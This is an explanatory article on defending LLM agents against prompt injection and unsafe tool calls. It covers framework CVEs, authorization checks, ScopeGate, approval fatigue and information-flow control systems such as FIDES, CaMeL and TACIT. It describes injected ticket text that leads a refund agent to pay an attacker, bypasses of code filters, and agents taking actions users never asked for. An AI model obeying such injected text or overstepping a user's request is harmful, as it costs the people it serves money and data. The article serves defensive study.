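Many similar flaws preceded the one in Semantic Kernel's search. In April 2023, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) described one in LangChain's LLMMathChain, which answers mathematical questions. The component ran the model's output as Python, so a prompt injection could run any code the attacker wanted. The flaw's severity score was 9.8 out of 10. An assessment added to the entry in February 2025 found no evidence of exploitation.

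*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of remote code execution (RCE) flaws in such apps, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, searches a framework's source code for chains of function calls that lead from a function that application developers can call to one that executes code. It found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, from which the researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 received CVE numbers.

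Several of the flaws were in LangChain. Its functions for answering questions about spreadsheets and other tables ran the model's code without checking it (CVE-2023-39659), and so did PALChain, a component that solves problems by having the model write a program (CVE-2023-36095). Another function ran code contained in a prompt file it loaded (CVE-2023-34541), a flaw other people had already discovered.

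Liu and colleagues then tested 51 public applications that seemed likely to run generated code. They broke into 17, of which 16 allowed code execution and one allowed SQL injection. In 14 cases they could take lasting control of the server. Some articles give smaller numbers for the frameworks, apparently because they cite an earlier version of the study. For example, *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks.

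The researchers had looked for applications of a risky type, so a success rate of one in three doesn't mean that a third of all applications with a language model were vulnerable. But few of the 34 that withstood the attacks did so because of good security. Thirteen malfunctioned during the test and ten couldn't run code at all. Only two were protected against generated code, because they ran it in the user's browser instead of on the server.

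PandasAI, another of the 11 frameworks, had a defence much like Semantic Kernel's. It restricted which keywords and functions the generated code could use, but the researchers bypassed it using features of Python. They also bypassed LlamaIndex's fix for a flaw, using a third-party library. Semantic Kernel's list of forbidden names repeated a design that researchers had defeated elsewhere about three years earlier.

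Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, provide a more recent count. They collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and examined how an attacker would exploit each one. The model was a necessary part of the attack in only 41:

| What happens in the attack | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| A program runs code or an expression that the model generated | 20 |
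| A database runs a query that the model generated | 7 |
| The model chooses a tool or its arguments for a privileged action | 7 |
| An application displays the model's output unsafely | 4 |
| A program mishandles the output while parsing it or passing it on | 3 |

Most published flaws in this kind of software are ordinary ones unrelated to model output, like LangGraph's checkpoint flaws. But of the 41 that do involve model output, 51.2% are rated critical, the highest severity. They can also be hard to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of automated repair tool and model on them, and 16 of the combinations fixed none of the flaws in at least one category.

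The dataset ends in 2025, before the two Semantic Kernel flaws. It also contains little about attacks like the $4,000 refund, because these catalogues list flaws in published software. The rule that would stop the refund belongs in the shop's own code, so such an attack would probably never get a CVE number.

### How far does the comparison with SQL injection go?

Microsoft compares today's agents to early web applications, which passed visitors' input straight into database queries. The comparison is almost exact for the hotel search, since in both cases data reached an interpreter as part of a command. The fix for those database queries also works for the hotel search, because a program can keep the city separate from the code that compares it.

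The remedy is less useful when the model writes the whole query, as in the SQL injection that Liu and colleagues found, because no part of the command comes from a developer. Developers can still restrict the database account so that a hostile query can read only a few tables and change nothing.

The comparison fails at the model because prompts have no equivalent of a parameterized query. The customer's text also has to influence the action for the model to do its job, since "the kettle is broken and I want my money back" is supposed to lead to a refund. The developers want the model to act on that sentence and ignore the hidden paragraph, but the two differ only in meaning.

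Filtering a ticket is also harder than filtering a form field. Liu and colleagues note that many prompts can produce the same code, and that an attacker can write them in everyday language without knowing much about computers.

| Text | Where it goes | Can a program reliably stop it from acting as an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's ticket | The model | No |
| A single value from the model | A fixed query or filter | Yes, by keeping the value separate from the code |
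| A complete query from the model | A database | No, but the account's rights can limit the damage |
| An amount and an account number from the model | The payment service | Yes, but the values may still be unauthorized |

The refund call already has the protection a parameterized query provides, because the function name and the three values arrive separately and no value can change what the function does. The shop still loses $4,000 because the values themselves are the problem. A closer comparison from the web is a site that shows any order whose number a visitor types into the address bar. A parameterized query wouldn't help there either, since a stranger's order number is a valid value, so the site has to check who owns the order.

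## Which checks on tool calls follow?

The $4,000 refund went through because the dispatcher checked only the tool's name and the argument types. It could have run four more checks. The table lists all six in the order they apply to a tool call, for a shop that never refunds more than $200 at once.

| Check | What it stops | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have this tool? | A call to `export_orders` | Any call to `issue_refund` |
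| Does the call parse and fit the schema? | A refund with no order number, or an amount of "forty" | $4,000 to `acct_7731` |
| Is each value on an approved list or in range? | The $4,000, and the account `acct_7731` | $90 for a kettle that cost $40 |
| May this customer have this refund? | The $90, or a refund on a stranger's order | A $40 refund that nobody asked for |
| Must a person approve it? | Whatever the person notices | Whatever the person misses |
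| What can the tool reach while it runs? | A connection to an attacker's server | Any payment through the shop's own payment service |

Most frameworks include the first two checks. The shop has to supply the rules for the others, since they depend on its orders, staff and network.

### Which tools the agent has

*Capability gating* means deciding in advance which tools an agent may call. The prompt builder describes only those tools to the model, and the dispatcher rejects calls to any others.

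The list can differ between sessions. OpenAI's *Tools*, the reference for its Agents SDK, describes a setting called `is_enabled`, which can be a function that checks the session and returns whether to offer the tool. The shop could use it to offer `issue_refund` only to customers with an order recent enough to return. A hostile ticket from anyone else then couldn't produce a refund, whatever the model wrote.

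The names of settings can mislead developers. In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, `allowed_tools` only approves the listed tools in advance, and the model can still call others, although the name makes it look like a list of the agent's tools. Anthropic tells developers who want to hide a built-in tool to put it in `disallowed_tools`.

The dispatcher should also record the calls it refuses. Mellafe Zuvic points out that in LlamaIndex, an open-source framework, a call to a missing tool returns an error message to the model but raises no security alert. One such call may be a model error, but ten triggered by the same customer's tickets are probably not accidental.

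### Whether the call fits the schema

Next, the dispatcher parses the argument string and checks it against the tool's schema. Microsoft recommends limits on length and range as well as type. If the shop's order numbers are always a letter and four digits, the schema can reject anything longer, which leaves little room for injected SQL.

A numeric limit can fail when the value is NaN ("not a number"), a special value that exists in many programming languages and that Python's standard JSON parser accepts. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects a refund when `amount > 200` lets NaN through. Mellafe Zuvic found this bug in an early version of his own security software. A safer rule accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the limit.

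### Whether each value is on a list or in range

Microsoft also recommends comparing values with known good ones instead of searching for known bad patterns. Its developers drew the same lesson from the Semantic Kernel search flaw.

The refund agent's `destination` argument should always be `original_card`, so the shop could remove the argument and have `issue_refund` look up the card itself. The model then couldn't supply a wrong value, but a customer whose card has expired would have to deal with a member of staff. The shop could also remove `to` from `send_email`, since it should always be the logged-in customer's address.

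The `body` of an e-mail is harder to check, since no one can list all the acceptable e-mails. The shop can limit the length and strip out links, but a wrong or rude message would still pass.

### Whether this customer may have this refund

*Per-call authorization* checks whether each tool call's argument values are allowed for this user in this session. Capability gating can't do this because it happens before the argument values exist. A fixed list can't do it either when the allowed values differ between customers. For example, the order number `A1042` should be allowed only for the customer who placed that order.

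The shop could write the check like this:

```python
def may_refund(args, session):
    order = orders.get(args["order_id"])
    return (
        order is not None
        and order.account == session.account
        and args["destination"] == "original_card"
        and 0 < args["amount"] <= order.price - order.refunded
    )
```

The model supplies only `args`. The account comes from the login, and the price and any earlier refunds come from the order database. A hidden paragraph in a ticket can change the refund the model requests, but not the numbers the function compares it with.

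A refund can still be paid twice if the model requests it twice in one reply and the dispatcher runs both calls at once, because each call may check for an earlier payment before the other has made one. Many payment services accept an *idempotency key*, a label for one particular refund, so that they can recognize a repeated request and pay only once.

*Tool Approvals*, in Vercel's AI SDK documentation, gives a similar example for payments. Its rule denies any payment unless the user is an administrator. For administrators, it sends payments above 1,000 to a person for approval and lets smaller ones run. The user's role comes from the application, so the model can't make anyone an administrator.

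Where the check runs also matters. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect". Developers can also use OpenAI's SDK to attach checks to a whole agent, but when several agents pass work along, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer. An agent in the middle could request a refund without triggering either.

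In the Claude Agent SDK, developers can put their checks in a function called `canUseTool`, but if they have also listed `issue_refund` in `allowed_tools`, the SDK approves the refund without calling that function. The TypeScript version prints a warning when it detects this. For checks that must also apply to approved tools, Anthropic recommends a *hook*, a function that runs before every tool call. The shop can avoid the problem by calling `may_refund` in the first line of `issue_refund`.

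### The ScopeGate paper

Mellafe Zuvic looked for this kind of check in the source code of three products: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. His June 2026 preprint also measures how often models attempt unauthorized calls and proposes a control called ScopeGate. He is the paper's only author and tested ScopeGate himself.

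| Product | What it checks by default | What happens to the argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and in common cases the arguments have the right format | They go to the tool. Callbacks can observe the call but can't reliably veto it |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | They go to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list, and the access key permits that type of action | The toolkit forwards the amount, customer, payment and other values to Stripe |

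All three frameworks have capability gating by default. None has a default check that inspects the concrete values in a call and blocks it unless a rule allows it. LangChain offers human approval, but developers have to add it. In LlamaIndex, each tool's developer has to build the approval step.

The audit covered public code at fixed versions, so it can't rule out further checks inside the services that Stripe runs. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't classify the missing check as a vulnerability in any product, because the products' documented design leaves that check to the developer. The danger arises when a developer gives an agent a tool that moves money and relies on the framework's normal dispatch.

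The 27-model comparison is meant to show that this danger is real. Low-cost models attempted the unauthorized action at a mean rate of 0.603, and flagships at 0.189. Individual models varied a lot. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, while the flagship GLM-5.2 did so in about 9% of tests. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and Mellafe Zuvic sorted the models himself, by price and suitability for heavy traffic.

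An average attempt rate can be a poor guide to how a model will behave in one application. For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the attempt rate in Spanish was 4% when the attack text resembled part of the user's task, compared with 24% when it made crude demands. But in a separate Spanish scenario about a payment agent, the model attempted the unauthorized payout in all 10 trials.

ScopeGate sits between the model and the tools. In simplified Python, it works as follows:

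```python
def decide(call, context, policy):
    try:
        rule = policy.tools.get(call.name)
        if rule is None:
            return "deny: scope"
        for name, allowed in rule.allowed_args.items():
            if call.args.get(name) not in allowed:
                return "deny: authorization"
        if rule.money:
            amount = call.args[rule.amount_field]
            if not (is_finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
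                return "deny: money"
        if (rule.side_effecting and rule.needs_idempotency
                and not context.idempotency_key):
            return "deny: idempotency"
        return "allow"
    except Exception:
        return "deny: error"
```

A call to a tool that the policy doesn't mention fails at once. Otherwise, each restricted argument must be on its list, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling, and the call must include an idempotency key if the tool requires one. Any error during these checks also leads to a denial, and no model is involved in the decision.

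This design is sound, but it covers less than "authorization" suggests. The ceiling is one number for the whole tool, so with a ceiling of $200, ScopeGate would allow a $90 refund for the $40 kettle. ScopeGate takes only the idempotency key from the session. The shop could stop refunds on other customers' orders by loading the customer's own order numbers as the approved list when the session starts, but it would still need something like `may_refund` to compare the amount with the price.

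ScopeGate denied the change of payout account that LangChain's normal dispatch had let through. Mellafe Zuvic then ran further tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the checks, with altered spellings, invisible characters, wrong types, odd amounts or missing keys | ScopeGate allowed 0 |
| 40 rounds against a GLM-5.2 attacker that saw the reason for each denial | ScopeGate allowed 0 of 29 unauthorized calls. Nine other calls were malformed, and two were legitimate and went through |
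| 10 unauthorized payouts attempted by Latam-GPT | ScopeGate denied all 10 |
| 10 legitimate calls from two low-cost models | ScopeGate denied 0 |

The zeros in the first three rows are less impressive than they look, because the list of approved payout accounts had only one member, and a program that compares values exactly was bound to deny every other account. These tests can reveal mistakes in the code, as the prepared attempts did when they exposed the NaN bug, but they can't show that no other mistakes remain. Mellafe Zuvic limits the results to the attacks and the number of rounds he tried.

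The last row matters more to a shop, because wrongly denied refunds anger customers. Ten calls are too few to establish how often that happens, since zero denials in ten would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in four.

### Rules that the model can't write

Suppose a developer makes refund limits flexible by having the model read each ticket and choose a limit for the session. The paragraph in the ticket that leads the model to request $4,000 could also lead it to set the limit at $4,000, and the refund would pass the check. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular.

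His requirement is that no part of the policy may come from model output, directly or indirectly, at any stage, and that the policy stays fixed for the whole conversation. This excludes a list of approved accounts that the agent can add to, and a settings file that the agent's own tools can edit. Read strictly, it also excludes a policy file drafted by a coding assistant, even if a developer reviewed every line. Few teams are likely to go that far. The main danger is that text from a ticket gets into the rules, and developers can prevent most of that by reviewing the file before release and making sure the running agent can't change it.

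Approvals need the same protection as rules. In the standard chat setup for Vercel's AI SDK, the customer's browser sends the whole conversation, including any approvals, back to the server each time. The server rechecks the arguments and the policy, but Vercel acknowledges that someone who forges a valid-looking approval can still skip the human review. Vercel's signed approvals would stop this, but only if the developer has set up a secret key for them.

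### When a person has to approve

Microsoft suggests considering four things when choosing which tools need approval: side effects, the sensitivity of the data, whether the action can be undone, and how much it affects at once. Both `issue_refund` and `send_email` have side effects that are hard to undo. But a shop would gain little from the agent if staff had to approve every refund, so it might require approval only for refunds above $100.

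LangChain supports thresholds like this. Its approval component pauses the agent when the model calls a listed tool and waits for a reviewer to approve, edit or reject the call. A function called `when` can check the arguments and let small refunds through without a pause. LangChain runs this function again when the agent resumes. If the result has changed, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection.

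Suppose a shop's `when` function requires approval once the day's refunds exceed $1,000. A refund pauses at 11 p.m., and a manager rejects it the next morning. By then the day's total has reset to zero, so `when` no longer requires approval and the refund goes through despite the rejection. The function should therefore depend only on the call itself.

Reviewers make mistakes as well. A manager editing a refund might type 400 instead of 40, which is still a valid number, so the authorization check should run after the review. The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody responds to a review request. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises denying the action if the review times out, which would suit refunds too.

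The larger problem is that people approve most of the prompts they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through, one of the approval prompts contained a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

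Anthropic had an interest in these figures, because it published them to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so a manager responsible for the shop's money would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more worrying for the shop, because boredom is likely to affect a manager in much the same way.

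*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains.

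In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Fewer and clearer approval prompts would probably help. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions. Some may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different one, but they had evidently read it. For a $150 refund, the prompt should show the price of the order, the card charged and the customer's own words rather than the model's summary, which could repeat a false claim from the ticket.

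Earlier actions also matter, because an attacker who wants a $180 refund without a review could ask for $90 twice, and each refund would look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers this kind of problem and includes an approval screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and to their combined consequences.

A second model can review calls without getting tired, but testers have misled such reviewers too.

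### What the tool can reach while it runs

The last check applies after the dispatcher has started the tool. The operating system and the network can restrict which files the tool opens and which servers it contacts, regardless of its code.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a rule in the Claude Agent SDK forbids changes to a folder called `/secrets`. The rule covers the agent's file tools and the shell commands that the SDK recognizes, but a script that the agent runs can still write to the folder directly. A sandbox enforced by the operating system would block that write.

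None of the refund agent's four tools runs generated code, so a sandbox is less useful. The shop can still limit the tools' network access to the ticket store, the order database, and the payment and mail services. It can also use a payment key that permits only refunds, so a hijacked tool couldn't change the shop's payout account. These limits don't stop a bad refund, because it goes to the service the tool is supposed to contact.

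Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration and anything that needs network or host access weakens the isolation. Semantic Kernel's download helper weakened isolation in this way.

### Five proposed refunds

Suppose the customer who bought the kettle has opened a ticket, and order `A1077` is a stranger's $35 toaster. The shop has a limit of $200 per refund and requires approval above $100. The model might propose any of these refunds:

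| Proposed refund | Arguments | Tool and schema | Lists and ranges | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | `A1042`, 40, `original_card` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong destination | `A1042`, 40, `acct_7731` | Passes | Stops | |
| More than the order total | `A1042`, 90, `original_card` | Passes | Passes | Stops |
| Another customer's order | `A1077`, 35, `original_card` | Passes | Passes | Stops |
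| Permitted, but nobody asked for it | `A1042`, 40, `original_card` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All five calls get past the checks that frameworks usually provide. None is large enough to need approval, and the network limits allow them all because they use the normal payment service. A list with one approved destination is enough to stop the second call, but stopping the third and fourth requires the order database.

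In the last case, the customer only wanted to know how to descale the kettle, but the model generated a refund call as a friendly way to close the ticket. That call is identical to the correct one, so no check on its values, however strict, could tell them apart. The difference lies in what the customer wanted, and a manager who saw only the call would have the same difficulty.

Anthropic has tried to catch actions of this kind in Claude Code with a model that reads the user's messages alongside the agent's tool calls. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the model missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the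 project's history.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, recommends keeping an agent's permissions distinct from the user's actual request. The shop could do this for refunds by adding a "request a refund" button to the ticket form. `may_refund` could then check for an open request from that customer, which would block the refund for the descaling question. Customers who only wrote "I want my money back" would also have to press the button, which is slightly less convenient.

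Without the button, one such refund can lose the shop at most the price of the customer's own order, but the total could still be large. If an attacker put a hostile sentence in the kettle's product description, and the agent read it in every session about a kettle, the agent might refund everyone who wrote in. A daily limit on total refunds would at least make the shop notice.

### Who is responsible for safe defaults?

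Most of these frameworks run a tool without approval unless the developer asks for something else.

| Framework | A tool with no approval setting | How the developer changes this |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Runs | Set the tool's `approval_mode` to `always_require` |
| LangChain | Runs, even when other tools need approval | List the tool in the approval component |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs | Set `needs_approval`, or attach a check to the tool |
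| Vercel AI SDK | Runs | Set `toolApproval` |
| Claude Agent SDK | The SDK denies calls that need approval, though file reads and some other calls run | Add a rule, a hook or a function that approves the call |
| Strands Agents, with its approval component | Waits for approval | Add the tool to the allowed list |

According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a tool without an entry is approved automatically, so if a developer added `export_orders` and forgot to configure it, the tool would run without review. The approval component from Strands Agents would hold the same tool call for a person to review.

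The argument for making frameworks responsible for safe defaults is that developers tend to keep whatever they start with. A missing check causes no error, and a demonstration works just as well without it. The framework's makers have thought about the danger, while many developers first learn of it after something has gone wrong. Sample code adds to the problem because people copy it. One of Microsoft's samples turns approval off "for sample brevity", with a comment that developers should turn it on in production.

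The argument for making the developer responsible is that a framework can't distinguish a fair $40 refund for a kettle from an excessive $90 one, or a tool that sends money from one that looks up the weather, unless someone specifies the difference. If the framework asked for approval every time, people would also learn to click through the prompts or turn them off. Claude Code used to ask by default, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Microsoft's sample comment, which comes from a weather program, has the same weakness, because a shop that followed it literally would need staff to approve even weather lookups.

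The second argument is strong against approval prompts for every tool call, but much weaker against rules enforced by code, which don't tire anyone. A framework can detect that a tool has no rule without any data on the price of a kettle. It could require developers to mark the tools that have side effects, and refuse to start until each one has an authorization function or an explicit statement that it doesn't need one. The shop would still have to write `may_refund`, but the framework wouldn't start if the shop forgot.

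## Can a framework track which content influenced a tool call?

The checks on a refund's order number, amount and destination do not depend on how the model arrived at those values. A framework can also track where the text in the prompt came from, and refuse a sensitive call if a stranger wrote any of it. In this technique, called *information-flow control*, each piece of data has a label that follows it through the program.

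A framework builds the prompt, so it can record everything the prompt contains. But it can't determine which sentences the model relied on, so the safe assumption is that every sentence in the prompt influenced every tool call. Acting on that assumption blocks a lot of legitimate work, and most research on labels for agents tries to reduce how much is blocked.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels

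An *integrity label* records whether untrusted content could have influenced a piece of data, and a *confidentiality label* records how secret the data is. *SPA* (2026) traces both ideas to classic models of computer security, Biba for integrity and Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality.

In the simplest version, data is either trusted (1) or untrusted (0), and either private (1) or public (0). If a program computes an output from the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the labels combine like this:

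integrity(output) = min(integrity(*x*₁), …, integrity(*x*ₙ))

confidentiality(output) = max(confidentiality(*x*₁), …, confidentiality(*x*ₙ))

The output is no more trusted than the least trusted input, and no less secret than the most secret one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this rule to agents by giving the model's reply the combined label of everything in the prompt. Suppose a customer called Ana opens the ticket about the kettle:

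| Content | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Ana's ticket | 0 | 1 |
| Ana's order record | 1 | 1 |
| The model's reply | min(1, 0, 1) = 0 | max(0, 1, 1) = 1 |

Any tool call in the reply is therefore untrusted and private.

The label "private" is too crude for `send_email`, because Ana is allowed to read about her own order. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list the people who may read something. When information with two such labels is combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, Ana and the shop may read Ana's order, and Ben and the shop may read Ben's. If the model has seen both records, only the shop may read what it writes next, so the framework blocks an e-mail to Ana even if the e-mail never mentions Ben.

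The usual integrity policy allows a sensitive tool to run only if the call is trusted. This would stop the $4,000 refund, because the hidden paragraph was in the prompt, but it would also stop Ana's honest $40 refund. The agent has to read the ticket to learn that the kettle is broken. Once the ticket is in the prompt, every call is untrusted, so the shop would never pay a refund.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a system called FIDES that keeps untrusted text out of the prompt, so that the main model's calls can stay trusted:

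1. When a tool returns something less trusted than the prompt, the framework stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model can use that name as an argument in another tool call, and the framework fills in the content when it runs the tool. The agent could forward a ticket to a manager this way without the main model reading it.
3. If the task requires understanding the text, the main model can send a question to a *quarantined model*, a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
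4. If the main model needs the answer to decide what to do next, it can ask for a narrow one, such as yes or no, and look at that.
5. Before each tool call, the framework checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the tool's policy.

The quarantined model comes from the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

If the labels and policies are right, untrusted text that the main model reads won't trigger a tool that requires a trusted call, however persuasive the text is. The narrow answers in step 4 are a deliberate exception. The guarantee also doesn't cover the quarantined model's answers, since an e-mail can still persuade that model to write an empty summary.

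The confidentiality guarantee covers only direct flows. Suppose the agent e-mails customers unless a private note marks them as suspected fraudsters. A customer who gets no e-mail can guess what the note says, although the agent never sent it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every outgoing call after the agent had read something private.

FIDES also assumes that the user is trustworthy, which suits an office assistant working for an employee. The refund agent's user is the customer, so the shop would have to label the customer's chat messages as untrusted, which the design allows.

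### The version in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES in Agent Framework on 20 May 2026 as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES is part of the core Python package from version 1.3.0, and developers have to turn it on. Microsoft's documentation says a .NET version is coming.

The released version uses *middleware*, code that runs around every tool call. One part attaches and combines the labels, and another checks each call against the developer's limits for that tool. Setting `accepts_untrusted` to false on `issue_refund` would produce the strict rule that blocks every refund. A separate setting, `max_allowed_confidentiality`, limits how secret the content in the prompt may be when the tool runs.

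Microsoft demonstrates the feature with an agent that sorts bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read a file of secret keys and post it as a public comment. The framework lets the agent read the file but labels its content private. The comment tool accepts only public content, so the attack fails even if the model obeys the instructions.

By default, the framework hides untrusted tool results from the main model, as in the paper. It labels all of the quarantined model's output as untrusted. The documentation doesn't mention the paper's exception for narrow answers, so a team that wanted it might have to build it.

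Developers can have the framework ask for approval instead of blocking a call. With the refund agent, a manager would get approval requests for every refund that depends on a ticket and would soon stop reading them. A dry-run mode, which only logs the calls it would have blocked, seems a better way to start.

According to Microsoft's release post, the output of an unlabelled tool is treated as trusted, but the documentation gives untrusted as the default for unlabelled data. If someone forgot to label `read_ticket`, the hidden paragraph would count as trusted under the first default, and the refund would pass the check. Developers should set the default themselves and test it with an unlabelled tool.

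### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a quarantined model, but it fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program that contains all the tool calls. Tool results are values inside the program, and the planning model never sees them. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value depends on, and checks the developer's policies at each tool call.

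For the refund agent, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
orders = find_order(session.account)
ticket = read_ticket(session.ticket)
choice = quarantined_model(
    "Which order does the customer want refunded?",
    ticket,
    allowed=[order.id for order in orders] + ["none"],
)
if choice != "none":
    issue_refund(choice, price_of(choice), "original_card")
```

The hidden paragraph can't add a line to this program. It can only influence `choice`, which determines whether the last line runs and for which order. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and don't count it as a failure of CaMeL, because every branch was already in the plan.

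A program can follow a fixed plan and still use the wrong values. If it also asked the quarantined model for the amount and the account, the hidden paragraph could supply those values, and the planned payment would send $4,000 to `acct_7731`. CaMeL can block this payment, but only if someone has written a policy that forbids it.

CaMeL assumes that the request is trustworthy and that the planning model, which can't see the tools' output, knows its format in advance. The refund agent always gets the same request, to handle a ticket, so a developer could write the program once, review it, and do without the planning model. That might well be the best design for refunds, although it would handle unusual tickets badly.

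### Code that a compiler checks

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes its actions as Scala 3 code and a compiler checks the code before it runs. TACIT's capabilities are close to Hardy's. They are program values, such as file handles, that carry permission to use something.

The compiler records in each function's *type* which capabilities the function can use. A *pure* function uses none, so it can't write to a file or contact a server. TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent's code can process the contents only with pure functions. A function that converts a secret to capital letters compiles, but one that writes the secret to a file doesn't, because its type includes the file. If the agent prints a classified value, the user sees the content on a separate channel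 and the agent sees only asterisks.

TACIT treats the agent's model as untrusted, but it trusts the compiler, the library of capabilities, the program that runs the code, and any local model that the developer allows to read secrets. Its guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers, leaks through timing, or whatever an outside command does once the agent has permission to run it. Scala's capability checking is still experimental.

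In their own test, Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model in which hostile text or a dishonest user tried to obtain secrets. Neither of the two models revealed any with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Writing Scala didn't seem to make agents worse at ordinary work. In simulated customer service for a shop, including returns, three models solved 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks by writing Scala than with normal tool calls.

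TACIT wouldn't stop the $4,000 refund by itself, because `issue_refund("A1042", 4000, "acct_7731")` would compile. The shop could instead give the agent an object for each of Ana's orders, with a `refund()` function that takes no amount and no account. The agent's code then couldn't express the fraudulent refund. This resembles what Hardy wanted for the compiler at Tymshare.

### Results on AgentDojo

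AgentDojo is a 2024 benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Researchers hide attacks in the data the agent reads during these tasks, then measure how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, using GPT-4o, against an attack that names the tools the agent should misuse. They corrected AgentDojo's scoring errors, such as counting an attack as successful when the framework had blocked the call. After these corrections, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them.

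The zero result is weak evidence of how well labels would work in practice. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Developers don't have a list of the fields that attackers will use. The result does suggest that the checks work when the labels are right.

The checks had a large cost. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it.

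| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Hiding text in variables recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. Costa and colleagues describe the overall loss as modest, which is hard to accept for GPT-4o. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, where it was 16 points ahead of an ordinary agent with checks, though both models are now old.

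Banking is the setting most like the refund agent. In 43.8% of its tasks, the agent must read something, such as a file with payment instructions, before it can know what to do. FIDES often blocks these tasks by design.

Odersky and colleagues compare CaMeL's and TACIT's results on the same four settings. They ran TACIT themselves and took CaMeL's numbers from the original paper.

| Model | System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
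|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 53.8% | 1.4% | 52.8% | 48.6% | 0 of 963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 50.5% | 64.3% | 56.9% | 40.0% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 81.4% | 74.3% | 62.5% | 68.6% | 1 of 963 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 52.9% | 68.6% | 59.0% | 47.6% | 1 of 963 |

In TACIT's one failure, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker recommended another. AgentDojo counted the mention as a successful attack, though it arguably wasn't one.

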